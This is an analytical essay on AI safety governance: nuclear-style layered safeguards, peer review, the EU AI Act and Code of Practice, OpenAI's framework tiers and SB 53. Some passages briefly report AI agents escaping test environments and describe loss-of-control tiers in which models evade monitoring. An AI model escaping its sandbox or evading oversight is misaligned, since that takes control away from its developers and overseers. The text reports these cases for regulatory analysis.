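David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wants AI laboratories to work more like airlines and nuclear plants, with several layers of safeguards so that one human mistake does not lead to disaster. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* summarises his essay for *The Atlantic*. The 2026 incidents support his diagnosis. Anthropic admitted that in the incidents it disclosed in July, it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. Testers need to switch off some safeguards to measure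 what a model can do, but they can add others outside the model, such as a sealed network and a live monitor. Extra layers help less if a single cause can defeat them all, as with the reactor's generator and pump.

David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, made the third proposal in the Los Angeles Times. He called for a body like INPO in which leading AI companies would review one another. He argued that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, and that the companies have most of the experts. The main obstacles he identified were that companies would not want to lend their best staff or expose their secrets, and that firms that refused to join could undermine the scheme.

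Secrecy is probably a bigger problem for AI companies than the comparison with INPO suggests. In 1979 most US nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies, so a company that taught a neighbour to run its reactor better lost no customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a reviewer from one company who learns how a rival trains its models could use that knowledge. Reviewers employed permanently by an independent body, as Victor suggests, would reduce this problem.

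Victor also worries that the US government can no longer credibly threaten to step in if self-regulation fails. This seems too strong, since in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. But it acted on national security grounds, and it has not shown that it would do the same to a company that failed a peer review. After a White House meeting on 29 September, AI executives promised internal controls and outside analysts in place of government rules. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which is a weaker constraint than the one Peach Bottom's owners faced.

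In Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath adds that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a file of model weights. These differences matter more for an international treaty, where inspectors would have to find undeclared models, than for a review among a few well-known companies. His warning about cartels does apply to such a review, because large companies could use "safety" standards to keep out smaller rivals. He therefore wants the state to enforce the rules in the background.

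A smaller proposal in the US Senate is closer to what aviation did after the TWA crash. In September Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member investigation board that could subpoena evidence but not regulate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. This would separate investigation from punishment without requiring anyone to agree first on how safe AI should be. The bill mainly covers cybersecurity, however, so the board might investigate an attack like the one in July but have no reason to look at a false police tip.

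## Common risk terms in EU rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act uses several of these borrowed terms to set legal duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models pose, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not. The Act defines "risk", but much of the other vocabulary comes from standards bodies and a voluntary code.

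### The Act's definition of risk

Under Article 3 of the Act, risk combines how likely harm is to occur with how severe it would be. The wording is the same as Guide 51's except for one extra "an". This definition suits the Act, which takes much of its structure from EU rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

The main alternative was ISO 31000's "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which another standard, ISO/IEC 23894, applies to AI. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and wrongly marks down women. If the company's objectives are profit and a good reputation, its main risks are lawsuits and lost customers, and both are small as long as nobody notices the bias. Under the Act's definition, the risk depends on how many women lose a fair chance of a job and how badly this harms them, whether or not anyone finds out. A company could reach the same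 result under ISO 31000 by making fairness one of its objectives, but a law cannot guarantee that companies will do so. Another drawback of ISO/IEC 23894 is that its drafters had narrow AI systems in mind, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

The product-safety definition does not fit everything the Act protects. Engineers have long graded the severity of injuries such as burns and broken bones. But the Act also covers fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, and it is much harder to say when one violation is twice as severe as another.

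For the most capable models, the Act adds the term "systemic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. In finance, the same term means a failure that spreads from one institution through the whole system.

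High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under a literal reading of this definition, a danger could stop being systemic once newer models overtook the model that posed it, even though the people exposed to it would be no safer. The Act reduces this problem by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities.

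### A European standard still in draft

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to help companies comply with the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their draft on risk, *AI Risk Management* (2026), follows the product-safety approach. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft's annex on ISO 31000 contains no requirements.

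The committee adapted its definition of risk management from a guide for medical-device standards, and most of the process would be familiar to medical-device makers. Providers start from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then follow the usual steps from identifying hazards to judging the residual risk. They must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable level. Two companies with similar hiring software could therefore both comply while accepting very different rates of wrongful rejection.

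The standard is still a draft. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, collected comments on it from May to July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German consultation that ran until 11 November. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let AI standards skip the final vote, as an exceptional measure, if the consultation went well. The committee would then address any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first published version could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

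A companion standard on quality management is further along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the standard's approval vote closed in June but lists it as not yet harmonised, so following it does not yet give a company a legal presumption of compliance. The delay matters less now that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

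A process that starts from an intended purpose is hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. The Commission relies on a separate code for general-purpose models.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

In July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Companies that sign agree that, before releasing a model, they will work through a sequence of steps much like the one in older risk management standards.

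They begin by looking for hazards, which the Code calls "systemic risk sources". It lists 37 of them: 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight; 10 propensities, such as a tendency to deceive; and 13 other factors, such as the model's tools and number of users. Whatever else they find, developers must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
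- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They then write scenarios showing how each risk could arise. The number and detail of the scenarios need only be "appropriate", and the Code does not require HAZOP, STPA or any other named method for finding hazards.

Next, developers model how each risk could lead to harm and estimate its probability and severity. This follows the logic of probabilistic risk assessment, but the Code does not require numbers. One company could call a cyberattack "unlikely" and its impact "high". Another could estimate a 1–5% chance per year of €100 million to €1 billion in damage, which implies an average loss of €1 million to €50 million a year. The Code allows both formats, although nobody can compare the two estimates.

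The modelling methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The Code names no qualifying methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what they are. Best practice is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the companies help set the standard they must exceed.

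The draft European standard instead uses "state of the art" to mean currently and generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. A promising method that only one laboratory has tried could therefore be state of the art under the Code but not under the standard. A company that builds a general-purpose model and sells hiring software based on it would have to work with both meanings.

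Developers decide what is acceptable by dividing each risk into tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers are largely capability thresholds, because developers must define them by what a model can do but may choose whether to add estimates of risk. A tier therefore need not include a probability or a severity, which fits poorly with the Act's definition of risk. Developers must justify how their tiers keep risk acceptable, which partly fills this gap, but the Code does not set an acceptable level of risk or require tiers for different risks to allow similar amounts of harm.

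The Code requires developers to add a safety margin, as engineers do when they make a lift cable several times stronger than its heaviest load requires. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model's abilities may grow after the assessment, that the tests may have missed something, and that people may get round the safeguards. The Code does not say how large the margin should be. If a tier begins at 60% on a hacking test, a developer might treat it as reached at 50%. That margin is enough only if better tools would raise the score by less than ten points.

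The last step is what ISO standards call risk evaluation. If the company judges the risks acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. The company sends its reasons for judging the risks acceptable to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This justification resembles a safety case, but under the Code the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

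Two exemptions, like marginal risk, depend on comparisons with other models. First, a company can skip some steps, including outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code and never went through the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Second, the Code's security duties do not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but it covers more models each time someone releases a powerful one for download.

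### What the Commission can enforce

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until a year later, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July the Commission adopted procedural rules for its tests, which cover access to models through programming interfaces, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

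The office enforces the Act, not the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code. X, which offers the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the office's first two sets of information requests, sent in late August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

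On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many times their agents had escaped from test environments and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also raised the possibility of formal investigations.

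The Commission's new enforcement team has 38 people, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). A team of that size can much more easily check whether companies have written down their risk tiers than redo the estimates behind them.

### One document for two laws

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document intended to satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It is both the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and the public summary of the framework that the company maintains under the Code. The document sets three tiers for most risks, and the upper two matter most.

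| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model removes obstacles that stop small groups from attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks | With tools, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | It gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
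| Loss of control | It roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | It outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None stated | None stated |

For biological and chemical threats, tier 2 uses a fixed baseline, measuring the model's help against the tools available in 2021.

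The empty row is a weakness because manipulation is one of the four specified risks for which the Code requires tiers. Developers can use other criteria only for some other risks. The Code makes no exception for influence operations, although OpenAI argues, perhaps rightly, that monitoring after release may work better against them than tests before release. The full framework, which the AI Office can read, may contain tiers that the public summary omits.

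OpenAI's acceptance criteria cover the scale and probability of harm, whether its safeguards are sufficient, and a safety margin. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". The criteria do not include a number, and an outsider cannot tell from these phrases how much risk would stop a release. The safety margin is more concrete, since OpenAI treats a one-off test as showing the least a model can do and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

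The company also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It notes that this framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk".

### Definitions of catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

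- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's new framework gives more than 50 deaths as an example of severe harm, without including serious injuries. The April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The same danger can therefore fall into different categories under these definitions.

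| A model could contribute to… | Specified systemic risk in the EU Code? | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Severe harm in the 2025 Preparedness Framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack, planned with its expert-level help, that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | No |
| A large cyberattack, closely directed by criminals, that causes $2 billion in property losses | Yes | Probably not, because humans supervise it | No |
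| A campaign that manipulates voters across a country | Yes | No | No |

A company can reasonably reserve its strictest internal rules for larger disasters than the law covers. But readers told that a model's catastrophic risk is low need to know which definition the company used. The definitions in SB 53 and the Preparedness Framework both include numbers for severity but not for probability.

### The Oxford comparison

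In October 2025, an Oxford-led group compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the medical-device standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) found that the companies tended not to state which definition of risk they used. Most started with a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards describe a procedure for finding them.

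The companies' thresholds were also linked only implicitly to likelihood and severity. It was unclear whether a company's tiers for different risks represented similar levels of danger, or how to translate a test result into an estimate of real-world harm.

The similar terms "model evaluation" and "risk evaluation" added to the confusion. AI developers' model evaluations are tests, which belong to risk analysis. In the standards, risk evaluation is a later stage, so a company can publish dozens of model evaluations without having done a risk evaluation.

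The companies were ahead of the standards in some respects. They used outside testers, staged releases, and quick checks that trigger deeper tests when a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability. The standards rarely include these practices, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Replacing the companies' frameworks with existing standards would therefore lose some useful safeguards.

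The comparison covers published documents, so the companies may do more internally. Some of the frameworks have since changed. OpenAI now states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four specified risks, which partly answers the criticism. But its new framework does not include any such estimates, so outsiders still cannot see how it gets from a test score to a level of risk.

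### Agreement in words and in substance

Common terms make companies easier to compare. A reader who knows the Code can quickly see that OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation. An auditor trained on medical devices will know what to ask about residual risk. The terms also help companies work across borders. METR (2025) drafted a template for safety frameworks that marks which clauses come from the EU Code and which from SB 53, so a developer can meet both with one document. When the Code came out, Georgetown University's CSET suggested that it might shape expectations worldwide.

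Shared terms can also hide disagreement, since two companies may both call their cyber risk "acceptable" while tolerating very different amounts of damage. Different words would at least give readers a reason to ask whether the claims are comparable. A company can also fill in every required heading without committing to any limit.

The common terms still seem useful, because the AI Office now has the authority to ask what companies mean by them. It could give every developer the same scenario, such as an attack on a power grid, and ask for estimates of the yearly probability, the damage, and the share of attacks that the developer's safeguards would stop. The estimates would be rough, but if one company's were 50 times another's, the office could find out whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

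The Code is more exact about non-state attackers, which it defines as a group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with no existing access to the target. A company can test its security against this definition by hiring ten such people to try to break in. Nuclear regulators similarly describe the attackers that a plant's security must be able to stop. The Code has no comparable definition of acceptable risk, so each developer writes its own.
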